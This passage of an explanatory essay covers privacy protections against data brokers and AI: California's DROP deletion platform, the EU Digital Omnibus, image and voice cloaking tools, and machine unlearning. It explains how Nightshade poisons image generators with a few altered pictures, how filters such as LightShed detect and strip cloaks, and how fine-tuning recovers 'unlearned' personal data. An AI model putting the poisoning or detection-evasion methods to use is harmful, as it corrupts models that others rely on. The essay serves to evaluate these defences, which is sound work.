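Data brokers often collect information about people without asking them, so people may not know that a broker exists, let alone that it has a file on them. California requires brokers to register with the state, so residents at least have a list of companies to contact.

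In practice, the register has not been enough. van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent requests for access to personal data to all 543 brokers then on it. More than 40% never replied, in apparent violation of the law. Others asked for personal details they did not already have, to verify the requester's identity. Brokers have a good reason to check, because otherwise anyone could obtain or delete someone else's file. But people trying to reduce what a broker knows about them may have to give it new information first.

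*Let My Data Go* (2026) tested how data brokers handle opt-out and deletion requests by submitting them under invented identities. Brokers should have had no records on these people, so the researchers could tell when an answer was wrong. They found erroneous responses, significant non-compliance and widely varying requirements for requests. Often, they could not tell whether a broker had considered a request.

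The public figures are also incomplete. Brokers must publish how many requests they receive, grant and deny, and how quickly they respond. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that only 9% of 522 registered brokers fully met the transparency requirements after the Delete Act, California's 2023 law on data brokers, took effect. Of the 250 brokers whose request procedures the researchers examined, more than 43% did not let people exercise all their privacy rights.

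Publicity has helped a little. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that code on brokers' websites had made it harder for people to exercise their right to remove their data, and that much of this code disappeared after The Markup drew attention to it. But even if the brokers cooperated, writing to 543 companies at ten minutes per request would take about 90 hours, and the librarian would have to start again whenever the brokers bought new data.

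### California's central registry

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) replaces those hundreds of requests with one. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened it to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) says submitting a request takes less than ten minutes.

Only California residents can use DROP, so suppose again that the librarian lives in Sacramento. CalPrivacy's *How DROP works* explains that she first confirms her residency through a separate state identity service. DROP stores the result of this check but not the information she used to pass it. She doesn't have to send identity documents to any broker, which avoids much of the problem that van Kempen and colleagues found.

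She then enters her name, date of birth and ZIP code. She can add email addresses, phone numbers, her car's identification number and the advertising identifiers of her phone or television. Each extra detail gives brokers another way to find her records.

DROP does not give brokers these details as plain text. It passes each one through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and even a small change produces a completely different one. Each broker standardizes its own records, for example by removing capital letters and special characters, then hashes them in the same way. A record matches the request if:

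hash(broker's standardized record) = hash(librarian's standardized details)

CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* lists six kinds of match. An email address or phone number is enough by itself, but a name counts only with other details, such as a date of birth and ZIP code. Brokers choose the lists that fit the data they hold.

This protects privacy but allows only exact matches. Suppose a broker has the librarian's correct name and birth date but the ZIP code of a flat she left in 2019. A person comparing the two records would probably notice the resemblance, but the hashes would be completely different, so the broker would find no match on that list unless she had also entered the old ZIP code. She can enter several names, ZIP codes, email addresses and phone numbers, but she has to remember them.

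Hashing also hides some details, such as phone numbers, less well than others. Any broker that can hash its own phone numbers can, in principle, hash every possible ten-digit number and learn which ones are on the deletion list. The rules forbid brokers from using the list for anything other than handling deletion requests, so the privacy of these numbers depends on enforcement as well as hashing.

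The broker then reports one of four results for each request, and DROP shows a request as pending until it does.

| Status | What the broker reports | What it may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | It found her and deleted what the law requires | Exempt data, data she gave it directly and some backup copies |
| Opted out of sale | The details matched more than one person | Her data, which it can no longer sell or share |
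| Exempted | It found her, but the law lets it keep the data | All the exempt data |
| Not found | None of its records matched | Nothing, or a file under details she did not enter |

The second row could apply if the librarian shares a phone number with her husband. Deleting everything linked to the number might erase his data without his permission, so the broker must instead stop selling both people's data.

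DROP handles repeat collection better than Meta's form or robots.txt does. Brokers must download and process new requests at least once every 45 days, and they must keep enough information to recognize people who have asked for deletion, even if they found no match the first time. If a broker with no file on the librarian buys one in March, it must check the new data against its list before selling it, and delete what it holds on her. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) shortens the cycle to 30 days, and CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* lists January 1, 2027, as the effective date.

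But DROP has substantial exemptions. Brokers can keep publicly available information, such as public records, and some sensitive health information that other laws cover. A company that acts as a broker can also keep what a customer gave it directly, so if the librarian signed up for a shop's offers, DROP would not make the shop delete her email address. DROP also applies only to companies that have registered as brokers.

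### Whether the deletions happen

Use of DROP has grown quickly, though most Californians have not used it. CalPrivacy reported over 325,000 users in July 2026 and over 550,000 by early October. In a November 24 release, it reported over 600,000 users, or roughly 1.5% of the state's residents, and said each had obtained more than 200 deletions on average. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported the same figures.

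CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) suggests that the system's benefits are widespread. By October, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. DROP sends requests to more than 650 brokers. If the average user's 200 deletions each came from a different broker, a little under a third of the brokers deleted data about that user. The others may have had no data about the user, exempt data, or a file that did not match.

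All these figures come from the brokers' own reports. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, an article for the privacy company Sirveil, points out that brokers report "deleted" whether they held only a phone number or a detailed profile. A broker may also delay deleting archived copies until it restores or uses them. Tobin suggests that CalPrivacy publish the number of requests with each status, which would show how often brokers claim exemptions or fail to find a person.

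Better evidence would come from comparing what brokers held before and after a request. The Markup and its partner CalMatters began such a test in June 2026. In *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), The Markup asked residents to use their right of access to find out what some of the largest brokers knew about them. Volunteers were to ask again after the August deadline and see what the companies had deleted, kept or added. The test would still rely on brokers to answer honestly, but a company that reported a deletion and later produced the same file would have contradicted itself.

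From 2028, brokers must undergo an independent audit every three years. An auditor could sample requests marked "deleted" and check whether the data is still in a broker's systems, which consumers cannot do. CalPrivacy proposed detailed audit rules in November 2026, and Tobin urges the public to ask for this kind of sampling.

A broker that fails to delete data faces a penalty of $200 per request for each day of delay, so one that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* describes much smaller fines from August and September 2026. LocateSmarter had to pay $116,490 for failing to register and for violating rules on opt-outs. Cybba and SalesIntel Research had to pay $52,400 and $36,400 for registering late. The penalty for missing the registration deadline is $200 a day, so those two fines would correspond to 262 and 182 days.

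Registration matters because DROP can't send requests to unregistered companies. But these cases don't show how CalPrivacy will treat a registered broker that falsely reports a deletion. Brokers began processing requests only in August, so it is too early to expect many such cases.

The librarian would have to rely on the state to act. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends letting consumers sue brokers themselves. California's Assembly Bill 883 moves a little in that direction, but only for judges and elected officials. From July 2027, the state attorney general and local government lawyers can sue on their behalf, and courts can award extra damages for willful violations.

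### What a deleted broker file changes for AI

When a data broker deletes someone's data, models already trained on it do not change, but the deletion may keep the data out of later models. Brokers must now disclose whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers on the 2026 register that sell data to these developers. It also says little is known about what the developers do with the data, because no law requires them to explain it in detail.

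Suppose one of these 32 brokers sold a dataset containing the librarian's file to a developer in July, then deleted the file in September. Later buyers should not receive her file, but the first developer still has its copy. The Delete Act requires brokers to pass deletion requests on to the contractors and service providers that handle data for them, but not to customers who have already bought the data.

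The librarian could instead write to the first developer. Until the end of 2026, California law lets a business refuse to delete information it obtained from someone other than the consumer, which would include data from a broker. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 923, removes this exception on January 1, 2027. The new law also lets a business keep a list of people who have asked for deletion, so it can screen them out of data it buys later. But the librarian would have to know which developer bought her file.

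DROP may limit inference more than it limits training. Brokers sell predictions about people as well as facts, and when someone requests deletion, brokers must also delete their inferences about that person. These predictions can cost people money. Stanford HAI describes how General Motors sold brokers data on its customers' driving without the customers' explicit consent, and the brokers used it to make risk scores for car insurers. Many drivers then paid higher premiums or lost their insurance.

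If brokers delete the librarian's data, insurers and advertisers have less information specific to her, but brokers can still learn general patterns from the 98.5% of Californians who have not used DROP. A shop that already knows what she buys can apply those patterns to her. DROP would also do little to stop a chatbot from recalling facts about her from public web pages, or someone from cloning her voice from the history society's video.

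### The EU's proposed rule on AI training

California has made it easier for people to opt out with data brokers, while the EU is considering a law that would confirm that AI developers don't need people's consent. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents member state governments, agreed on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council describes the changes as a simplification in the title of its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

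*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German-language analysis, explains that the main provision on AI, a new Article 88bis, would state that organizations may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Meta and other developers already rely on this ground, but whether the law allows it has been disputed. The new article would settle that question in their favor.

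The article would not necessarily settle every case. Cornelißen says the balancing test for legitimate interest would remain. noyb's *AI* (2026) instead describes the article as a rule that would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Cornelißen's reading fits better with the article's reference to legitimate interest, but noyb has reason to expect that the test would become weaker in practice. A regulator or judge balancing the two sides may give more weight to AI development if the GDPR specifically names it as a permissible use.

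In November 2025, the European Commission originally proposed giving people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. The Council's version instead refers to the existing right in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons. Meta could keep accepting objections without reasons, but the reference to Article 21 would not require it or any other developer to do so.

noyb argues that the reference adds nothing, because Article 21 would apply anyway. This is true where a developer relies on legitimate interest. Cornelißen says that the Council would apply the right to all uses of personal data for AI, whatever their legal ground. That would be an extension, since Article 21 does not currently cover data that a company uses under a contract, for example. In either case, the librarian would still have to find out about each use before she could object to it.

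Three other changes could affect her. AI developers could retain sensitive information, such as health data, only if it had ended up in their training data incidentally. They would have to delete any they found, or keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties if deletion was technically impossible. Companies would also find it easier to refuse people's requests to see their data if the requests were excessive or unfounded. Access requests are one of the few ways people can learn what a company holds about them.

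Under the third change, if a company replaced the names in a dataset with codes, the data would not count as personal in the hands of a buyer who could not identify anyone. The people in the dataset would then have no right to object to the buyer's use of it. Much would depend on how regulators judge whether a buyer can identify someone, because AI agents have made it easier to match a nameless profile to a real person.

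The best argument for the Council's approach is that developers could not train a general-purpose model on web data if they needed everyone's consent. A clear rule would also spare developers and regulators years of argument about whether such training is lawful. The balancing test and the right to object would still offer some protection. The EU may also hope that clearer rules will help its companies compete.

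noyb replies that the companies with the most to gain are large American ones, which have collected Europeans' data for decades and can now use it for a purpose that people did not expect when they provided it. Few European companies have as much data or money. The provision would also cover people who had never been customers of an AI company. The impossibility of asking everyone on the web is a weaker argument in Meta's case, because Meta has its users' contact details and could ask them for consent through the same app in which it tells them about the training.

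The Council also dropped the Commission's proposal for websites to respect an automatic browser signal about cookies, which would have let people state a preference once instead of answering a banner on every site. The signal would not have covered AI training, but it would have applied to a person across sites, which robots.txt can't do.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to a netzpolitik.org report that Cornelißen cites, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Germany's main complaint was that the text did too little to protect trade secrets. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.

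## Altering files so that models cannot learn from them

Cloaking is meant to work even against people who would ignore an opt-out request. Before posting a file, its owner runs it through software that alters it slightly, so that people notice little change but a model learns the wrong thing from it.

Researchers at the University of Chicago built three widely used tools for altering images. Fawkes protects faces, Glaze protects an artist's style, and Nightshade sabotages models trained on pictures without permission. AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang presented in 2023, alters voice recordings for similar protection.

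### How the software chooses the change

Cloaking takes advantage of the encoders described earlier, which turn a photograph or a voice clip into a list of numbers. An encoder can react strongly to changes that people barely notice, so a carefully chosen adjustment to thousands of pixels can move those numbers a long way. In its basic form, the software searches for the change δ that solves this problem:

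minimize Dist(Φ(*x* + δ), Φ(*t*)), subject to |δ| < *p*

The original file is *x*, and its owner posts the cloaked version, *x* + δ, where δ is the change made to the file. The file *t* is a decoy, such as a photograph of someone else. Φ (phi) is the encoder, so Φ(*t*) is the decoy's list of numbers, and Dist is the distance between two such lists. |δ| measures how noticeable the change is to a person, and *p* is the most the owner will accept. The software repeatedly adjusts δ to bring the cloaked file's numbers closer to the decoy's while the file still looks like the original to people.

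| Tool | Original file (*x*) | Decoy (*t*) | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | A photograph of a face | A photograph of a very different face | The model fails to recognize later photographs of the person |
| Glaze | An artwork | The same artwork redrawn in another style | A model fine-tuned on the art imitates the wrong style |
| Nightshade | A picture of one thing, such as a dog | A picture of another, such as a cat | The model draws cats when users ask for dogs |
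| AntiFake | A voice recording | A recording of another voice | The clone doesn't sound like the speaker |

The owner seldom knows which encoder a copier will use, so the software calculates δ with a publicly available one. The owner has to hope the same change will also fool other encoders.

### Faces

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) developed Fawkes to protect people from companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos to identify people by their faces.

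Suppose an encoder described each face with only two numbers and placed the librarian's at (2, 3). Fawkes picks a decoy at (8, 9) and alters her photographs until they land at (7, 8). A company collects the altered photographs and stores her name with that position. When a stranger later photographs her in the street, the unaltered picture lands at (2, 3). The nearest face in the company's database, one unit away at (3, 3), belongs to another woman. The librarian's altered photographs are about seven units away, so the system names the other woman. This protects the librarian but could cause trouble for the other woman.

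In the Fawkes team's tests, cloaks prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, even when the company used a different encoder. The team also tested three commercial services on photographs of one of its members. Ordinary cloaks defeated Microsoft's service every time and Amazon's 34% of the time, but never defeated the Chinese service Face++. A stronger cloak defeated all three every time.

A year later, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. An older recognition model failed to recognize cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. But when the researchers used the same public tools to make their own cloaked photographs and trained a model on them, it recognized cloaked users as well as it did other people. A separate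 detector found cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

A company could also defeat Fawkes without knowing it existed. The original version worked only against the model its makers had designed it against. An update in April 2021 worked against several more, but failed against a model published the month before. These tests used tidy collections of celebrity photographs, which are easier to work with than pictures scraped from the web, but they counted only the model's top guess, while a police officer might look through the top 50.

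Uncloaked photographs are an even simpler problem. In the Fawkes team's own tests, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's pictures were uncloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture could be enough to break the protection. The librarian's employer already shows three ordinary photographs of her on its website. If a colleague posts another that lands at (2, 3.5), it is only half a unit from the stranger's picture, and the system identifies her correctly.

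Shan and colleagues suggested that Fawkes users open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures that the encoder places near the user's real face. This kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs were uncloaked, but the user had to know which encoder the company used, which few people could manage.

### Artistic style

A style is harder to isolate than a face. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to redraw the painting in another style, such as Van Gogh's, and the result serves as the decoy. Both pictures show the same scene, so they differ mainly in style. If the decoy were an unrelated picture, much of the permitted change would go into disguising what the painting shows.

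Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an artist by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the artist's downloaded pictures. The researchers fine-tuned models on the work of 13 artists and asked other artists to judge the imitations. These judges rated the protection successful more than 93% of the time with Glaze, compared with about 5% without it. The figure was 87% when artists could apply Glaze to only a quarter of their work, and it stayed above 85% when the imitator tried several ways of defeating the protection. An ugly imitation counted as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable because few customers would want one.

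Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got much worse results for Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned a model on 18 cloaked pictures by each of ten artists and another on the same pictures without cloaks. Online workers then compared the two models' imitations:

success rate = judgments that favor the imitation from cloaked art / all judgments

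A rate of 50% means that the cloak made no difference, and a rate near zero means that it nearly always spoiled the imitation. For Glaze, the rate was 30% even when the researchers did not try to defeat it, whereas the Glaze team's own results implied at most 10%. The researchers attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control. When they processed the cloaked pictures with widely available tools before imitating them, the median rate rose above 40% for all three products. Choosing the best of four such methods for each picture raised the rate to about 50%. That gave the imitator four attempts against one, but a real forger could also try four times.

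The two studies also used different judges. Hönig and colleagues used mostly non-artists, because most of the artists they approached didn't want to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. These judges may have missed flaws that a professional would see, but many of an artist's customers would miss them too. Protection varied widely among the ten artists, and the tools give artists no way to check how well their own work is protected.

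### Poisoning a concept

Nightshade is meant to damage a model for everyone who uses it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that relatively few altered pictures can affect even a model trained on billions, because only a small share of the training pictures relate to any one word. In a dataset of 600 million captioned images, about 0.1% of the captions mentioned dogs. Someone who wants to change what the model draws for "dog" has to outweigh only those pictures and closely related ones. Ordinary pictures of dogs also differ in so many ways that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the altered ones all push it in the same direction.

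Corrupting a concept took 500 to 1,000 pictures with the wrong captions, but fewer than 100 pictures altered with Nightshade. Fifty were usually enough to make the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a cow when asked for a car. The damage spread to related ideas, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon." After attacks on 250 concepts, the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

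None of this would stop a model from imitating the librarian. Nightshade is intended to deter developers from using pictures from people who have refused permission.

Altered pictures deter developers less if developers can filter them out. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to make altered pictures and trained a detector on them. The detector caught 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade, missing two in every 10,000, and flagged no unaltered ones. If a developer used such a filter and an attack needed 100 altered pictures to get through, artists would have to post about 500,000.

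LightShed can also remove the changes made by either Nightshade or Glaze, so that a developer can train on the pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) found that the changes follow regular patterns tied to the content of the picture, which makes them hard for people to see but easy for software to find. Using both tools on one picture made the patterns easier to detect, so an artist who does this for extra protection may be making the picture easier to filter out.

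### Voices

A voice cloak has to fool the software that extracts the speaker's identity from a clip. *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning systems, compares the approach to vaccination because the speaker treats a recording before anyone tries to clone the voice. *Enkidu* (2025) describes a tool meant to work in real time.

*Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) describes a method that doesn't use a decoy. It chooses δ to make the model's error on each clip as small as possible. A model learns by correcting its errors, so it learns little from a clip on which it makes almost none. The method is for people worried that someone will train a model on their recordings. A system that clones a voice from a reference sample does no such training, so protecting against it may require a different kind of cloak.

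A bigger obstacle is that current systems need only short samples. An artist who cloaks most of their pictures may at least make an imitation worse, but a voice cloner needs only one uncloaked clip of a few seconds, even if every other recording is cloaked. The librarian would have to persuade the history society to replace its video and also cloak every other recording of her voice.

*De-AntiFake* (2025) challenges similar protections for voices, and Hönig and colleagues expect audio and video tools to have the same basic weakness as image tools.

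### Why later models have the advantage

Altering a photograph is a weak protection because a person has to do it before posting the photograph and can't improve the alteration on a copy that a company has already made. The protection fails if anyone ever uses a model on that copy that the alteration doesn't work against.

If there is a one in five chance each year that a new model will defeat a particular cloak, the chance that the cloak still works after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The photos could still be used to identify the person by then. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize them at 30.

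Improving cloaking software doesn't protect photographs that people have already posted. About 500,000 people had downloaded Fawkes by April 2021, when its makers released an improved version. If someone had cloaked all their photographs with the new version, the model it was designed to fool would have failed to recognize them every time. If they had cloaked half with the old version and half with the new one, the model would have failed only 6% of the time, because it could learn their face from the photographs cloaked with the old version. A company could also avoid cloaked photographs entirely by using only those posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

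Artists face the same problem. Version 2.0 of Glaze also failed against Hönig and colleagues' methods, and its makers then designed version 2.1 to resist them. The new version may protect new pictures, at least until someone finds another method, but it does not protect those posted earlier.

People have the advantage instead when they disguise their faces in front of a camera, for example with specially patterned glasses, because the model already exists and they can adapt to it. But few people want to wear a disguise every day, and the glasses might stop working whenever the company updates its model.

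### Whether weak protection is worth having

The makers of Fawkes and Glaze agree that future methods may expose files cloaked today, and they see the tools as temporary protection while laws catch up. Many artists can't stay offline until then, because they find customers by posting their work. Among the artists in the Glaze survey who post online, 53% had cut back or expected to because of AI imitation, and 55% of that group thought doing so would seriously hurt their careers. For an artist who will post anyway, a cloak that stops some careless imitators is probably better than none, as long as it doesn't spoil the picture.

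Cloaking is riskier for someone who would otherwise keep a picture private. If the librarian posts a family photograph because she trusts Fawkes, and a later model defeats the cloak, she is more exposed than if she had kept the photograph private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this objection and argue that people need legislation against invasive facial recognition instead of such tools.

Another argument for cloaking is that it makes ignoring people's wishes more expensive. Shan and colleagues point out that developers can disregard opt-out lists and instructions to crawlers for free, but a poisoned model may need expensive repairs. The first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. Even a good filter takes time and computing power to run on billions of pictures. But the expense of filtering is spread over the whole dataset, and developers already screen their data for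 other reasons, so it may not deter a large company. It would be negligible for an individual with 18 pictures to clean.

A detectable cloak could also signal that an artist refuses to have their work used. Unlike a robots.txt file, the cloak is part of the picture, so it remains when someone copies the picture to another site. If a developer discarded every picture that a filter flagged, the artists would have opted out without sending a request. A developer that removed the cloaks instead would struggle to claim it didn't know the artists objected. But the signal depends on the developer's goodwill, and cloaking was supposed to work without it. A detectable cloak can also draw unwanted attention, since police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

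By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works. The download count reflects demand for such protection, but it doesn't measure how well the tools work. It also doesn't measure how many pictures people cloaked, because one person may download several versions and use none of them.

Foerster and colleagues say they want to help artists by encouraging better tools, and they share LightShed's code only on request and for research. This restriction may slow a casual imitator, but a company with its own researchers could build a similar filter, since anyone can make the altered pictures needed to train one.

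### Making workplace instructions useless

*Anti-distill Skill*, a tool that appeared in April 2026, alters text to stop employers from copying workers. It was made in response to AI "skills" like those Colleague Skill writes from a coworker's messages and documents. Its author, kokimemo, says major technology companies now universally require employees to write down their expertise as skills, but gives no evidence that this is so widespread. The practice was common enough to attract press attention, including an April 20 MIT Technology Review article about Chinese tech workers who are training AI doubles and pushing back (listed in Hoover Institution, 2026).

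The worker gives the tool a finished skill file. The tool rates how much each part would help to replace the worker, then swaps the most valuable knowledge for statements that are technically correct but useless. For example, it might turn "call the supplier before Thursday, because the warehouse stops answering on Fridays" into "coordinate with stakeholders in a timely manner." The worker submits this version and keeps the original. The tool's three settings are supposed to keep about 80%, 60% and 40% of the core knowledge. The 80% setting is for employers who check carefully.

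For the worker, leaving information out of a file has an advantage over cloaking. A cloaked photograph still contains the face, so a better model may recover it. If the file leaves out the warning about Fridays, no future model can recover it from there. But the employer may still have the warning in the worker's old messages, which a tool like Colleague Skill can use.

kokimemo's announcement reports no tests, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run any. The percentages therefore describe what the settings are meant to do, and they may say little about how well an AI agent would perform with the altered file. When the Stanford researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, their digital twins became only slightly less accurate. The anti-distillation tool should do more damage, because it chooses the most useful parts to remove, but only if it can recognize them.

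The fair test described earlier for Colleague Skill would also work here, with some agents given the original file and others an altered version. If agents did equally well with the original and the mildest alteration, the mildest setting would not protect the worker. Managers who know the job should also try to identify the altered files, since a worker caught submitting one might lose the job the tool was meant to protect.

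## Removing a person from a trained model

Opting out and cloaking have to come before training. Once a developer has trained a model on the librarian's posts and photographs, she can only ask the developer to remove them, and "removal" can mean three things. The developer can train a new model without her data, adjust the existing model's weights so that it behaves more like one trained without her data, or leave the model as it is and add a filter that blocks answers about her. "Machine unlearning" originally meant the first two, but many researchers now use the term for filters as well.

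For the first two, the developer has to find her data. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of everything about them that it had used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator about the answer. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that its training data has no index of people. OpenAI could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing, then promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The Commission closed the case when the complainant did not reply. The record describes no change to any model that OpenAI had already trained.

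A search for the librarian's email address would likewise miss a gardening post she signed with a username.

### Retraining without the data

A developer can't delete one person's data from a trained model the way it can delete a row from a database. During training, each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so a single forum post affects every adjustment that follows it. The obvious remedy is to delete the post from the training data and train the model again from the beginning.

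Training is also partly random, because the software shuffles the data and usually starts from random weights. Two models trained on the same data will differ, so a definition of removal can't require one particular result. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare probabilities instead. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models:

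Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*]

The left side is the probability of getting a model in *S* by training on everything and then unlearning. The right side is the probability of getting one without ever training on *F*. If the two always match, nothing about the final model depends on the librarian's data. The equation describes a procedure, so to check it she would need evidence of what the developer did. Inspecting the weights wouldn't be enough, because different datasets can produce the same model and training can produce different models from the same dataset.

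Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to meet this standard with less computation. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between them. The system answers a question by combining the models' outputs in a vote. When someone asks for removal, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to training one at a time, saving a copy of the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the person's data was added.

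With 20 equal shards, one request affects 5% of the data. If *n* requests fall on shards at random, the average share of shards affected is:

1 − (19/20)^*n*

If the training data is split into 20 equal shards and deletion requests fall on them at random, the expected share of shards that must be retrained is 34% for 8 requests, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. The last case is three requests per shard, which is about where Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time.

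One person's request can affect as many shards as requests from sixty people. If the librarian has written 60 forum posts and the developer has distributed them at random, her request would affect about 19 of the 20 shards. Keeping each person's data in a single shard would solve this, but the developer would have to know whose data was whose, and OpenAI's reply suggests that OpenAI doesn't know this.

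SISA worked well on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled 8 removal requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.5 times as fast, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell 19 points because each model had learned from too few examples. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the loss to about two points. But the guarantee then covers only the data added later, so it doesn't help people whose pictures were used to train the starting model.

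Language models are even harder, and developers don't usually train them in shards. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues give two reasons in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). Developers have to plan for sharding before training starts, so it can't help with existing models, and such methods cost too much at the scale of generative AI. Twenty models can also easily vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but it is less clear how they would vote on an essay, and the developer would have to run all twenty for every answer.

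For a large language model, exact removal therefore usually means leaving the data out of the next model. The CNIL suggests that developers collect requests and handle them together when they periodically retrain, then give users the updated version and encourage them to delete the old one. Since companies replace their chatbots often, the librarian might not have to wait long. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version.

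The CNIL doesn't expect developers to retrain a model every time someone asks to be removed. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be too expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer should in principle find a solution.

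### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning relaxes the equation above. One version borrows the parameter ε from differential privacy and requires, for every set *S*:

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*]

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε brings the procedure closer to exact unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all methods with a proof of this kind are for simpler models, such as image classifiers. For language models, "approximate" mostly means that researchers changed the weights and then tested whether the model still gave the unwanted answers.

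The developer starts with a forget set, such as pages about the librarian, and a retain set, which is the rest of the training data or a sample of it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that most methods look for weights θ that make a sum of this form as small as possible:

λ_f × *L*_f(θ) + λ_r × *L*_r(θ) + γ × Ω(θ, θ₀)

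*L*_f is low when the model has lost the forget set, and *L*_r is low when it still does well on the retain set. Ω measures how far the new weights have moved from the original weights, θ₀. The developer chooses how much each term counts by setting λ_f, λ_r and γ. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the model's error on the pages about the librarian, whereas ordinary training changes them to reduce error. If λ_f is too high, the model gets worse at everything, and if it is too low, the facts remain.

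Early tests used invented people. TOFU, a benchmark released by Maini and colleagues in 2024, has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs on 200 invented authors. No model could have learned about these authors beforehand, so researchers could fine-tune a model on all of them, try to remove a few, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. Facts about real people, by contrast, are scattered across pages that nobody has listed, so a developer may find only some of them.

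### Whether forgotten facts come back

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on contact details from about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2, on the emails and some news articles, then used each method to try to remove the details of a fifth of the people. To see whether those details could still be recovered, they asked the model for them directly, put worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on 50 examples before asking again. The table shows results for four of the methods. The last column scores the model's answers to questions about the news articles, to check whether the model still worked.

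| Model | Details recovered by asking | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO, a related method | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO, which teaches a substitute answer | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
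| RMU, which alters the model's internal processing | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

All four methods appeared to have worked when the model was only asked the question. Fine-tuning then brought back more than half of the details for three of them. Some of that may be guesswork, since even the model that had never trained on the emails reached 13.1%. Work email addresses follow patterns, and Llama's original developers may have included some of these public emails in its training. The fairest target is therefore 13.1%. Without unlearning, the model was 47.5 points above that, and gradient ascent closed only 6.3 points, about an eighth of the gap. RMU closed almost nine tenths of it, but the model lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

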